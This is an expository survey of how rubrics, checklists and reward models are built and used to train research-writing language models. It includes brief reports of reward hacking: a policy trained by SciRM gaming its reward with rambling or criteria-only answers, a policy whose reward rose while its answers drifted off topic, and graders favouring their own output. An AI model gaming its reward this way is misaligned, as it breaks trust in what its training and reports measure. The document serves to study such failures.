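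Another experiment by Gunjal and colleagues suggests that the format also helps. They trained on HealthBench's own questions, using rubrics that various language models wrote without reference answers. Even the rubrics from Qwen-7B, a small model, led to a score of 31.9%, compared with 23.9% for a plain rating. Those rubrics are unlikely to have contained much medical information that the grader, GPT-4o-mini, lacked, so spelling out the requirements probably made grading easier.

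Rubrics may help most when the grader is weak. With Qwen-7B as the grader, a rubric raised the trained policy's score from 22.0% to 26.7%. The score rose less with GPT-4o-mini, from 25.3% to 27.9%, but it barely rose at all with a mid-sized Qwen model.

### A checklist against one overall score

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested the format more cleanly in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. They took 130,000 instructions from real conversations with chatbots and had a language model, Qwen2.5-72B, write a checklist for each. The same model then scored two responses to each instruction on every item, from 0 to 100. It did this 25 times per item, and the average was the item's score. If a program could check an item exactly, such as whether a word appears, its result counted too. The researchers treated the response with the higher weighted average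 across items as the better one, then used DPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the pairs that differed most on at least one item.

For comparison, the same grader gave each response one overall score, using nearly the same prompt but without the checklist. This score was also averaged over 25 attempts. A second comparison used Skywork, a reward model trained on preferences between responses. Higher is better on all five tests in the table.

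| Source of the training signal | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| One overall score | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| Checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

The checklist beat the overall score on all five tests, and training on the overall score made the model worse on each of them. In one example, the instruction was to translate a greeting into Spanish. Without the checklist, the grader gave an overall score of 100 both to a correct translation and to a string of fragments in several languages. With the checklist, it gave them 95 and 0.

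The comparison with Skywork is more mixed. The checklist led on the first three tests, which measure whether a response follows explicit instructions, the kind of requirement a checklist captures best. Skywork led on the two tests of general conversation, by a wide margin on AlpacaEval. A request for a literature review resembles both kinds of test because it has a few explicit constraints and many unstated expectations. The claim in the title may therefore not hold for research reports.

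Viswanathan and colleagues also found that Skywork was more accurate than the checklist at picking the better of two responses (89.9% against 80.7% on hard chat questions). Such accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well a reward will train a model.

### When the parts do not add up

A weighted sum treats the criteria as independent, but they often overlap. The bicarbonate rubric has an essential criterion for applying the right formula and an important one for showing the calculation. A response that gives the correct dose without the formula fails both and loses about a third of the total weight for one omission.

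Some criteria make sense only if the report has met another one first. If the scores are simply added, a report could earn credit for giving less weight to the unblinded trials even if it misidentified them. Chen and colleagues describe a method, GEAR, that takes such dependencies into account to avoid this false credit.

The grader's marks may not be independent either, so the marks on ten criteria may all reflect one overall opinion. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, point to the halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression influences the marks on individual criteria.

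The weights are usually not based on measurement, yet they can determine which report scores higher. Suppose a third report on the blood-pressure drug meets all three positive criteria but commits the fault. It scores 10/14, or 0.71, and loses to the report that missed one criterion but avoided the fault, which scored 0.79. An expert might defend a weight of either −4 or −2 for the fault, but with −2 the third report would win, 0.83 to 0.75.

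Weights may matter less than this suggests when the grader does the weighing. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the importance labels from their rubrics and kept implicit aggregation, the trained policy scored 38.8% on HealthBench, compared with 37.2% with the labels. Removing the pitfalls made no difference, and they suggest this is because a language model struggles to predict the mistakes a policy will make. The wording may also have contributed. One of their published pitfalls describes a fault ("does not mention the risks"), while another describes the absence of a fault ("must not incorrectly assume"). A program that gives both weights the same sign rewards one of the two faults.

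Even with sensible weights, adding up scores makes it hard to fail a report for one serious error. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026) describes a study of a Polish exam for a board that hears appeals over public contracts. Three judgments written by language models each contained fundamental errors, and human examiners failed them all, giving them 8 to 37 points out of 100. A model grader that had the official criteria and the correct legal analysis gave them 85 to 90. The grader may have missed the errors, or it may have noticed them and deducted too little. A veto, which sets the reward to zero when a report fails a key requirement, would help only in the second case.

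Training can widen the gap between a response's scores on individual criteria and its overall quality. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues in which a grader using the rubric preferred the trained policy's response on 85.8% of prompts, while graders without a rubric preferred the starting model's on 78.4%. The trained policy's responses were more complete but less concise, less accurate and worse overall.

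Comparing whole outputs may capture qualities that a list of criteria leaves out. Yang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality. Practising lawyers scored answers with expert rubrics and also picked the better of two answers. The ranking from the lawyers' choices had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended ranking, while the ranking from rubric scores had a correlation of 0.150. The comparisons also took less than half as long as the rubric scoring.

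Those correlations exaggerate the difference for training, because they pool about 50 judgments per task. In single judgments, the better answer won 66.9% of direct comparisons and 54.2% of comparisons between rubric scores. These figures are more relevant because a policy in training usually gets one verdict per output. They still favour direct comparison, and 54.2% is barely better than chance. However, the prompts that produced the three levels may have changed qualities that the rubrics did not cover. The result also may not generalize, since *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* cites a study of US law exams in which comparing answers with the help of a rubric only matched ordinary rubric scoring.

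A grader can also use criteria to compare responses. In *Open Rubric System*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) have a grader identify how two responses differ, choose criteria that bear on those differences, and compare the responses on each criterion from −2 (much worse) to 2 (much better). The grader therefore doesn't have to decide what a 7 out of 10 means. The reward is the weighted average of these verdicts, and choosing the weights is still a matter of judgment. Comparing every pair in a group of eight outputs would take 28 comparisons, so they pick one output at random and compare the other seven with it. Programs still check requirements such as length and can reject a response.

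### Biases of model graders

All of these methods rely on a language model's verdicts. Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* lists several biases in such verdicts, including preferences for outputs in a certain position, longer outputs and the grader's own writing. Graders also tend to be lenient.

Researchers measure the effect of order by running each comparison twice, with the two outputs swapped, and counting how often the verdict changes. They usually correct for the effect by combining the two verdicts. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) record a tie if the two runs name different winners. If one run names a winner and the other is a tie, they keep the winner. Scoring one report at a time avoids the effect of output order, but Chen and colleagues cite evidence that the order of the criteria in the prompt can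 also shift the scores. Shuffling the criteria and averaging the results should reduce that effect.

Length bias becomes visible when a test controls for length. In Viswanathan and colleagues' experiment, training with Skywork raised the model's win rate on AlpacaEval by 11.3 points, but by only 5.3 points on the length-controlled version. Rubrics can also favor longer reports, which have more chances to include each required point. A relevance criterion can counter this. In early runs, Viswanathan and colleagues' policy sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself, so they added to every checklist a requirement that the response address the request directly, without excessive or off-topic information.

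A grader's preference for its own output is harder to measure, because the high scores it gives itself may be deserved, or it may be lenient with every model. Pombal and colleagues therefore used criteria that a program could check. They measured how often the grader marked a failed criterion as met, then divided the rate for its own outputs by the rate for outputs from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On coding tasks, GPT-5's ratio was about 20. GPT-5 was also the most accurate grader, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so the ratio is based on few errors.

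On HealthBench, where no program can check the criteria, Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five graders as the standard. After they corrected for general leniency, GPT-5 overrated its own responses by 4.6 points out of 100, and the small model Gemma-4B overrated its own by 10.9. Llama models showed no strong preference for their own work. Self-preference was much stronger when graders compared two outputs than when they applied a rubric. A majority vote of graders from different companies reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it.

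If a grader adds the same bonus to every output from a policy, GRPO cancels it, because all the outputs in a group come from that policy. But if the grader gives more credit to the outputs that most resemble its own writing, training would gradually pull the policy toward the grader's style. Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to speed up reward hacking, but they did not train a policy to test this.

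Mahmoud and colleagues measured leniency by comparing graders with the majority verdict of three stronger models. On science questions, GPT-4o-mini, the grader in the main Rubrics as Rewards experiments, wrongly marked a criterion as met in 19.8% of its verdicts and wrongly marked one as unmet in 4.4%. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, the figures were 31.0% and 1.5%. GPT-5's errors were fewer and more balanced, at 4.1% and 2.9%. GRPO does not cancel this leniency, because a grader that passes almost everything erases the differences between good and bad reports, and a policy can learn which errors to exploit.

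A stronger grader is the most direct remedy for leniency, but prompts can help too. Pombal and colleagues tell the grader to mark a criterion as met only if the output satisfies every part of it. Another common instruction is to list a report's weaknesses before giving a verdict. Wolfe notes that asking for an explanation before the score improves accuracy, and starting with weaknesses focuses that explanation on what a lenient grader tends to overlook. But a grader told to find faults may invent some, as Shao and colleagues' proof grader could.

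Many of these remedies require more grading. Viswanathan and colleagues needed 92 hours on a machine with eight high-end GPUs to grade their training data with 25 scores per item. With five scores per item, grading took 40 hours and the results were about as good on two instruction-following tests, but the gains on FollowBench were less consistent, especially for requirements about content.

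## Where the criteria come from

A training set has thousands of questions, and each needs its own rubric. At the pace of Sharma and colleagues' annotators, rubrics for 9,000 questions would take about 250,000 hours, so language models write nearly all the criteria developers use for training. The methods differ mainly in what the model is given before it writes the criteria.

### Writing criteria from the question alone

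The simplest method is to generate the criteria with a single prompt. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* includes a prompt for a model to infer the ideal report from the question and list 7 to 20 weighted criteria. The prompt also supplies some stock criteria, such as a clear structure and a professional tone, which almost any report would meet.

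Suppose the question is whether a blood-pressure drug prevents strokes, and a trial of 12,000 patients found no difference. A model that writes criteria from the question alone can require a summary of the main trials and a discussion of side effects, but it can't require the answer to mention that trial unless it already knows the literature.

*DR Tulu* measured how vague such criteria are. It calls a criterion assertive if it specifies what a report should say, and descriptive if it only names a topic to discuss. When a model wrote criteria from the question alone, only 22% were assertive, compared with 56% when it saw search results first. But assertive criteria can be false. A model with search access scored the two sets 0.94 and 0.97 out of 1 for accuracy, but it didn't deduct for claims it couldn't verify.

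Criteria written this way may not help a grader much either. On about 565 pairs of reports, GPT-5's own criteria favoured the report that people preferred 60.8% of the time. When GPT-5 scored the reports without criteria, the figure was 60.3%, and a difference that small could easily be chance. With one general rubric for all questions, it was 48.8%, no better than random guessing.

### Searching before writing

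Some methods extract criteria from published papers, while others use an agent to search for evidence. Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026) treat writing criteria as a research task in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, DR-Rubric, has two stages.

In the first stage, an agent looks for what a grader would need to know, without trying to answer the question. It is prompted to find the facts a good answer must contain, the main competing views, the difference between surface knowledge and expert insight, and the errors models are likely to make. It searches for up to ten rounds and collects about 12 pieces of evidence per question. In the second stage, a model turns the evidence into criteria that a report either meets or doesn't. Some criteria prohibit something, such as making a particular false claim. All criteria have equal weight, so the reward is the share of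 criteria the report meets.

Mei and colleagues used GPT-5 and Gemini to write criteria for 1,000 questions, then used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The model had already learned to use search tools by imitating a larger model. They tested it on DeepResearch Bench, ResearchQA and LocalSearchBench. ResearchQA takes its questions and many of its criteria from survey articles, and LocalSearchBench contains questions about local businesses.

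| Source of the criteria | ResearchQA | DeepResearch Bench | LocalSearchBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (model before GRPO) | 69.9 | 39.4 | 36.0 |
| Supplied with the training questions | 73.2 | 42.6 | 37.1 |
| DR-Rubric, GPT-5 | 73.7 | 43.0 | 37.1 |
| DR-Rubric, Gemini | 71.7 | 41.5 | 40.0 |
| DR-Rubric, the policy itself (first round) | 70.2 | 39.2 | 36.7 |

GPT-5's criteria worked as well as the supplied ones, which came from physicians, survey articles and reference answers. This is useful for the many questions that have no such source. But the experiment lacks the most important comparison, with criteria that GPT-5 wrote from the question alone, so it can't separate the benefit of the research stage from the benefit of using GPT-5. The ResearchQA gains may also come partly from training on similar questions, since 300 of the training questions came from that benchmark's pool.

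Detailed criteria aren't always relevant. For a question about whether artificial turf with recycled plastic microbeads causes permanent lung damage, one group of GPT-5's criteria gave reports credit for stating players' breathing rates, and more credit for stating the volume of air inhaled in a two-hour session. The policy's criteria were vaguer, but one required the report to mention the lack of long-term studies, which is much more relevant to whether the damage is permanent. GPT-5's rubric had seven other groups of criteria, which may have covered that point.

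Letting the policy write the criteria removes the need for a stronger model, but it risks building the policy's mistakes into the reward. For a question about preventing strokes in a patient with an irregular heartbeat, the policy's first rubric rewarded answers that recommended overlapping two kinds of blood thinner, which conflicts with standard practice. The search stage hadn't prevented the mistake. The policy left it out of the rubric it wrote after a round of training, but the faulty criterion had already been part of the reward.

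Repeating the cycle can also end in collapse. Mei and colleagues deliberately ran too many rounds with a 30-billion-parameter policy. Between the first round and the fourth, its average reward rose from 0.24 to 0.66, while its average score on the three benchmarks fell from 50.8 to 22.7. Its answers were still coherent but no longer on topic. The researchers recommend stopping after two or three rounds.

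Xiaohongshu, the Chinese social media company that developed the method with Fudan University, already uses it in its business, according to 机器之心's *NeurIPS 2026｜小红书 × 复旦大学用DR-Rubric为开放式强化学习构建评分标准* (2026).

### Growing the question and its criteria from one tree

*DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gathers the evidence before writing a question to fit it. It starts with a topic from Wikipedia or a collection of scientific papers. A model splits the topic into up to six narrower questions and retrieves documents for each. It then splits those questions, down to three levels. A branch ends when the model can't divide it usefully or can't find documents to support the parts. The finished tree has about 55 questions.

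The model then works upward from the ends of the branches and produces one broad research question with an average of seven criteria. About 58% of the criteria are factual, and each of these comes with supporting documents, which the grader receives when it scores a report. The remaining criteria test reasoning, for example whether the report draws a comparison.

GPT-5.1 reviewed the 9,838 drafts. It revised 91.5% of them, dropped 7.9% and left 0.6% unchanged, so 9,064 questions remained. The whole process cost $180 in model fees, or about two cents per question.

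To test the value of the tree, Zhu and colleagues kept the questions, the grader and the training recipe the same and changed only how a model wrote the criteria. The table shows the average score after 75 training steps on three benchmarks: ResearchQA, DeepResearch Bench and ScholarQA-CS2, which tests the synthesis of scientific literature.

| Criteria | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (model before GRPO) | 60.8 |
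| From the question alone | 64.8 |
| From the question and search results | 63.3 |
| From the tree, without revision | 65.6 |
| From the tree, revised by DeepSeek-V3.2 | 67.0 |
| From the tree, revised by GPT-5.1 | 67.1 |

The tree did best, and a cheaper reviser worked as well as GPT-5.1. But the comparison favours the tree, because each question was written from one. The tree records what the question was meant to cover, while a model given only the question has to infer this. Real users' questions come without trees, and DeepRubric creates its own questions instead of writing criteria for existing ones. Its questions also reflect what is in Wikipedia and scientific papers, which may not be what people want to know.

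Adding search results to the question made the criteria slightly worse here, but *DR Tulu* found the opposite. In its test, 500 steps of training raised the average on four benchmarks from 54.7 to 55.6 with criteria based on the question alone, and to 56.7 with search-based criteria. The gap between the two kinds of criteria is under two points in both tests and could be noise. It's also possible that one search on a broad question returns passages about only part of it, and the criteria then overemphasize that part.

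Zhu and colleagues also tested the criteria directly. They took 750 reports and made a corrupted copy of each by changing three to five facts, such as names, dates or negations. The original scored higher than the copy in 93.9% of pairs with criteria from the tree, compared with 86.8% with search-based criteria. However, the reports came from their own trained model, which had learned to include the kinds of facts that tree criteria cover. This may have made the changes easier to catch.

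### Learning from people's choices between reports

Choosing the better of two reports is much quicker than writing a rubric. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* collected such choices for 5,651 questions and used them to train a model that writes rubrics. At least three annotators with master's degrees compared each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers removed weak reports beforehand, so most of the choices were difficult.

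The rubric writer generates several rubrics from the question alone, and a grader uses each one to score two reports. A rubric gets +1 if the report that people preferred scores higher, and −1 if it doesn't. The reward also includes a language model's rating of the rubric and a penalty for invalid formatting. GRPO then makes the writer more likely to generate rubrics like those with higher rewards.

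Before training, rubrics written by Qwen3-30B-A3B scored the report people preferred higher 58.5% of the time. Training the model to imitate GPT-5's rubrics raised this to 59.6%, and training it on people's choices raised it to 65.7%. The annotators agreed with one another on 71.4% of pairs, which the paper treats as a practical upper limit. A model could exceed that figure, because the labels are majority votes, which are less noisy than individual choices.

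The improvement was larger when the rubrics served as rewards. The researchers used different rubrics to train the same agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, and tested it on DeepResearch Bench.

| Rubrics used as the reward | DeepResearch Bench |
|---|---|
| None (agent before training) | 41.8 |
| One general rubric written by people | 42.9 |
| GPT-5, from the question alone | 43.4 |
| Writer trained to imitate GPT-5 | 43.4 |
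| Writer trained on people's choices | 49.3 |

The trained writer did no research, so its gains can't have come from finding new facts about the subject. It must have learned what people value in a report. A sample rubric for a report on common network failures favors explaining causes over listing names, and calls for practical troubleshooting steps. It also deducts points for technical errors but doesn't specify any, so the grader has to recognize them unaided. DeepResearch Bench suits such criteria because its main score measures general qualities such as depth and readability. The trained writer's advantage might be smaller on a test that checks for particular findings.

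At the recommended 10 to 15 minutes per comparison, the annotation took roughly 2,800 to 4,200 hours. Sharma and colleagues' annotators could have written rubrics for 100 to 150 questions in that time, but the trained rubric generator can write them for any number of new questions. Applying the rubrics still takes a lot of compute. The researchers trained the agents on 32 GPUs and needed another 192 to run the grader.

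### Splitting broad criteria

A criterion from any of these sources can be too broad to distinguish between two decent reports. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling for Open-ended Tasks* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly splits broad criteria into narrower ones and filters the results. A related method revises a rubric until it favours expert writing.

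In the blood-pressure review, "weighs the evidence" could be split into three criteria: the report gives the size of each trial, identifies which trials blinded their doctors, and gives less weight to those that didn't. Two reports that passed the broad criterion might then get different scores. But splitting can also produce overlapping criteria, such as "mentions blinding" and "discusses whether doctors knew the treatment", so the results need filtering.

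More criteria don't reliably help. Mei and colleagues trained four versions of their 8-billion-parameter model with rubrics of different sizes. The version trained with 5–8 criteria averaged 48.7 on the three research benchmarks. The average fell to 45.4 with 15–25 criteria, then rose to 49.4 with 25–30 and 50.6 with 40–50. The longest rubrics raised the average by about two points over the shortest, but required at least five times as many verdicts per report. On multiple-choice science and knowledge tests, the version trained with the shortest rubrics did best.

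### Adding and retiring criteria during training

A rubric written before training becomes less useful as the policy improves, because a criterion that every report meets no longer affects the advantages. A fixed rubric also can't penalize a fault that nobody foresaw. *DR Tulu* therefore changes the rubric as training proceeds:

1. Before training, a model searches for each question and writes initial criteria from the results. These stay in place throughout.
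2. At each training step, the policy does its own searches and writes a group of reports.
3. A rubric writer reads the reports, the sources that the policy found and the current criteria. It then proposes up to five new criteria. Some reward strengths or facts that only some of the reports contain, and others penalize faults such as copying sources word for word.
4. A grader scores each report on every criterion as 0, 0.5 or 1, and GRPO updates the policy.
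5. A program removes any added criterion on which all the reports scored the same. It ranks the others by the standard deviation of their scores and keeps only those at the top.

The rubric writer has an advantage over the policy because it sees what every attempt found. If one report out of eight cites a 12,000-patient trial, the rubric writer can add a criterion that requires citing it, and the other seven reports lose points. This partly makes up for the lack of a complete list of what a report should contain. But if none of the attempts finds the trial, the rubric won't include it.

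Ranking criteria by standard deviation may also keep some of the noisiest ones, because scores vary both when the reports differ and when a criterion is so vague that the grader's verdicts are close to random. And once a criterion is dropped, the policy gets no reward for continuing to meet it until the reports differ on that point again and the writer restores it.

The trained model, DR Tulu-8B, began as Qwen3-8B. It was first trained to imitate about 16,000 examples of research, mostly from GPT-5, and then trained with evolving rubrics on about 9,000 questions. GPT-4.1 wrote the criteria and GPT-4.1-mini applied them. Smaller rewards encouraged searching, correct formatting and accurate citations. The final run took 27,000 GPU-hours.

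| | ScholarQA-CS2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearch Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with search | 57.2 | 5.9 | 46.3 | 18.2 | 31.9 |
| DR Tulu-8B after imitation | 72.3 | 38.1 | 68.5 | 39.0 | 54.5 |
| DR Tulu-8B after reinforcement learning | 88.3 | 52.8 | 75.7 | 45.4 | 65.6 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch (30B) | 46.5 | 46.2 | 66.7 | 40.6 | 50.0 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 79.6 | 53.8 | 79.2 | 46.9 | 64.9 |

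Imitation accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement and reinforcement learning for the rest. The small model matched OpenAI's agent on average and cost about $0.002 per question, compared with $1.80. However, OpenAI's scores on HealthBench and ResearchQA come from samples of 100 questions. The small model leads Tongyi DeepResearch by 15.6 points, partly because ScholarQA-CS2 grades citations and Tongyi's agent doesn't provide them. Its average lead on the other three benchmarks is 6.8 points.

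Updating the criteria during training helped modestly. Training with only the initial search-based criteria gave an average score up to two points lower, and the gap widened as training went on. Most of the benefit of reinforcement learning therefore seems to come from having a rubric for each question, and a smaller part from updating it.

The method doesn't depend on a strong rubric writer. After 1,000 steps, the usual setup raised the four-benchmark average from 54.5 to 59.6. With Qwen3-8B as both writer and grader, the average reached 58.3. Because of limited memory, Qwen3-8B wrote its rubrics from the finished reports without seeing their sources. The small loss suggests that newly found sources may matter less than the design implies.

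A small demonstration shows how the method handles unforeseen faults. The researchers trained a model on a single request for a survey of retrieval-augmented generation (having a model look up documents before it answers). The initial rubric required only that answers mention the first paper on the subject. Some answers contained irrelevant Python code, so the rubric writer added a penalty for it, and the code became less common. A fuller initial rubric might have prevented some of this, so the demonstration exaggerates the weakness of fixed rubrics.

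*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) also adds criteria during training, by contrasting pairs of responses. According to *DR Tulu*, the important difference is that this method doesn't use search. A model that compares two reviews can notice that only one discusses blinding, but without sources it can't check whether the doctors in those trials knew who was taking the drug. *DR Tulu* doesn't compare the two methods directly. Its closest test is the run with Qwen3-8B, whose rubric writer also worked without the sources, although the initial criteria in that run came from a search.

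### One question under two methods

This table uses the blood-pressure question to compare a rubric written in advance, as in DR-Rubric, with one that evolves, as in DR Tulu. The events are invented, but the responses follow each method's rules.

| What happens | DR-Rubric | DR Tulu |
|---|---|---|
| The first search finds the largest trial | Requires reports to state that it found no difference | Makes the same requirement for the whole of training |
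| Two reports out of eight notice that doctors in the small trials weren't blinded | Rewards this only if its own search had noticed it | Adds a criterion that rewards it |
| Later, every report mentions the blinding | Keeps any criterion about it, which no longer affects the advantages | Removes the added criterion |
| Some reports begin to copy trial abstracts word for word | Penalizes this only if it predicted the fault | Adds a penalty |

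DR-Rubric's list is easier to audit, since a specialist could read it once before training and correct any mistakes. With DR Tulu, a specialist would have to keep checking, because a false criterion could appear at any step. DR Tulu's rewards are also harder to interpret, because a score of 0.7 late in training may reflect different criteria from the same score at the start. The reward could therefore stay level while the reports improve.

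### Which results are comparable

The fairest comparisons are those where one team changed the criteria and kept the policy, questions and grader the same. Scores from different papers are much less comparable, as the published results for DR Tulu-8B show.

| Source of the DR Tulu-8B score | ResearchQA | DeepResearch Bench |
|---|---|---|
| *DR Tulu*, final model | 75.7 | 45.4 |
| Zhu and colleagues, earlier version | 74.3 | 43.4 |
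| Mei and colleagues | 67.1 | 35.5 |

Mei and colleagues replaced live web search with a fixed collection of documents. In their tests, reinforcement learning lowered DR Tulu-8B's score on DeepResearch Bench, the reverse of the original result. Their claim to beat DR Tulu-8B with far less training data depends on these low scores. When they switched one of their own models from the fixed collection to live search, its score fell by 6.8 points on ResearchQA and 8.2 on DeepResearch Bench. Both drops are larger than most of the differences between ways of writing criteria.

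The score of 49.3 from rubrics learned from people's choices isn't directly comparable with DR Tulu-8B's either, because it comes from a 30-billion-parameter agent with a special procedure for handling long documents. The agent scored 45.2 with the same rubrics but a simpler procedure.

DeepRubric's comparison with DR Tulu is closer, since both teams started from Qwen3-8B and tested with live search, although they used different services to find papers. Zhu and colleagues report an average of 68.3 on three benchmarks after 750 GPU-hours, compared with 68.2 for an earlier version of DR Tulu-8B after 9,700 GPU-hours. The final DR Tulu-8B averages 69.8, so DeepRubric came within 1.5 points of it with about a thirty-sixth of the GPU time. Some of that saving came from training on a local document collection instead of waiting for web searches, so better criteria don't explain all of it. The number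 of reports written during training is a better measure because it doesn't depend on search speed. DeepRubric's policy wrote 71,680, about a seventh as many as the earlier version of DR Tulu-8B.

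## Training a reward model on human judgements

Instead of writing a rubric that states what a good report should contain, developers can ask people to pick the better of two reports and train a reward model on many such choices. The model may learn to reward qualities that nobody thought to list, but it also learns to reward whatever else influenced people's choices.

### From choices to scores

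Most reward models of this kind are scalar: they give each output a single number and no explanation. Developers usually take a language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next token, with one that produces a number. OpenAI researchers built a reward model this way in 2020 and used it to train a language model to write better summaries.

The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, connects the numbers to people's choices. It gives every output a score $r$ and assumes that the chance of a person preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

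$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1, and equal scores give 0.5. Training reduces a loss, which for a pair in which the person chose A is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

Suppose the model gives report A a score of 2 and report B a score of 1. The predicted probability that a person prefers A is $\sigma(1) = 0.73$. If the person does choose A, the loss is $-\ln 0.73 = 0.31$, and training widens the gap slightly. If the person chooses B, the loss is 1.31, and training narrows the gap, with a gradient nearly three times as large.

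Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same probability and loss as any other two scores one point apart, so a score means nothing on its own, and scores for reports on different questions aren't comparable. This isn't a problem for GRPO, which only compares outputs written for the same question.

With enough data, the gap between two outputs' reward scores approaches the natural logarithm of the odds that people prefer one to the other. If 99% of people prefer A, the gap is 4.6, and if 70% do, it is 0.85. The gap therefore measures how much people agree that A is better rather than how much better it is. Broken formatting that everyone notices can lower a report's score far more than a weak argument that divides its readers. This is a particular problem for research reports, because experts often disagree about them.

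### Reasoning before the verdict

A generative reward model writes out its reasoning and then gives a score or names a winner. Any capable language model can do this when prompted, but reinforcement learning can improve its verdicts. The trainer samples several judgements of the same text and rewards those whose verdict matches the recorded label. This gives judging a verifiable reward, and nobody has to write examples of good reasoning.

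In *Reward Modeling for Scientific Writing Evaluation*, Şahinuç, Dutta and Gurevych (2026) trained a reward model, SciRM, from the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. Its prompt contains the text to be judged, one criterion, the scoring scale and an example for each possible score. SciRM learned to judge the related-work sections of papers, for instance on whether they position the paper relative to earlier research, and peer-review comments, for instance on whether an author could act on them.

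During training, a correct score earned a reward of 1.5, a wrong but valid score earned 0.5, and malformed answers earned less. On a five-point scale, a guess of 4 when the label was 5 earned the same reward as a guess of 1. The model also tried to exploit the reward with responses that focused only on the scoring criteria, and it sometimes rambled until it reached the length limit. Şahinuç and colleagues countered both problems by penalizing very short and very long answers.

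In a second training stage, SciRM received its own earlier reasoning with an instruction to revisit the criteria, and it received the highest reward for correcting a mistake. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts. The last two columns are for tasks that SciRM never trained on.

| Grader | Related work | Review comments | Novelty verdicts | Revised paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 76 | 49 | 71 | 73 |
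| SciRM, first stage | 83 | 71 | 61 | 78 |
| SciRM, both stages | 83 | 69 | 74 | 78 |
| GPT-5.2 | 83 | 59 | 74 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 79 | 60 | 78 | 84 |

Training helped most on the review comments, where a 7-billion-parameter model overtook GPT-5.2. The scores in the novelty column are much weaker evidence that training helped. The task was to decide whether two summaries of reviewers' opinions agreed about a paper's novelty. The summaries agreed in 56 of the 76 cases, so a grader that always answered "agree" would have scored 74%, the same as SciRM after both stages of training.

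When the researchers removed the written reasoning, the fully trained model lost 25 points on the novelty task but only one to five points on the other three.

A generative model is more flexible than a scalar one because developers can change the criteria in its prompt without retraining it, or give it a reference answer. Şahinuç and colleagues left two of the criteria for review comments out of training, and their model still beat most of the untrained graders on those two. People can also read a generative model's reasons, but these can be unsound even when the score is correct, as with Shao and colleagues' proof grader.

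A generative reward model uses more computation than a scalar one, since it may write several hundred words for every score, while a scalar model produces only a number. Its whole-number scores also tie more often than a scalar model's decimals, and GRPO gets no training signal from a group of responses that all have the same score.

### IntelliReward: scoring questions about research papers

A good peer reviewer's question exposes a gap in a paper's argument, which takes much the same skill as weighing evidence in a literature review. Sharma, Vats and colleagues (2026), in *IntelliAsk*, trained a reward model called IntelliReward to recognize such questions. They rated questions yes or no on three qualities:

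- **Effort:** answering the question takes real thought, such as connecting different sections, and a quotation from the paper wouldn't be enough.
- **Evidence:** the question cites a particular result, assumption or claim and probes it.
- **Grounding:** the question concerns what this paper does and couldn't apply to almost any paper.

One question rated yes for evidence quoted a paper's claim to bypass a "time-consuming gradient computation" and objected that the method still needed gradients. A question rated no asked what the authors had changed to improve their recommendation system.

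The questions concerned 300 randomly chosen submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Human reviewers wrote some of the questions, and three language models wrote the rest. Four annotators, all co-authors of the study, skipped papers outside their expertise and read the rest in full, without knowing who had written each question. They labelled 572 question-paper pairs.

IntelliReward combines features of scalar and generative models. An open model, gpt-oss-20b, reads the paper and the question and writes a response. IntelliReward uses the model's hidden states for the last 50 tokens, which are the internal numbers from which the model predicts each token, and ignores any verdict in the response itself. Three small neural networks, one per quality, each convert these numbers into a yes or no, and the reward is the number of yeses, from 0 to 3.

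Only the small networks learn from the labels, so training took less than 30 minutes on one GPU. Training the large model as well raised accuracy by just one point. The table shows how often each grader matched the annotators on test questions.

| Grader | Effort | Evidence | Grounding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntelliReward | 70% | 76% | 70% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 54% | 49% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, fine-tuned | 61% | 53% | 45% | 53% |
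| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57% | 25% | 29% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 | 44% | 22% | 30% | 32% |

GPT-4.1's verdicts were less accurate than a coin flip, which would be right 50% of the time. Answering "yes" too readily would explain this, because the annotators answered "no" far more often than "yes". A grader that always answered "no" would have been right about 75% of the time, judging by the average ratings for each source and assuming the four sources were equally common.

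IntelliReward matched more than 70% of the annotators' "yes" labels and more than 70% of their "no" labels. No constant answer could do this, so IntelliReward had learned something about the annotators' standards, even though its 72% looks poor by that comparison. GPT-5 was not trained on the annotators' labels, so its low score may reflect a different standard more than an inability to judge.

### IntelliAsk: training a policy on those scores

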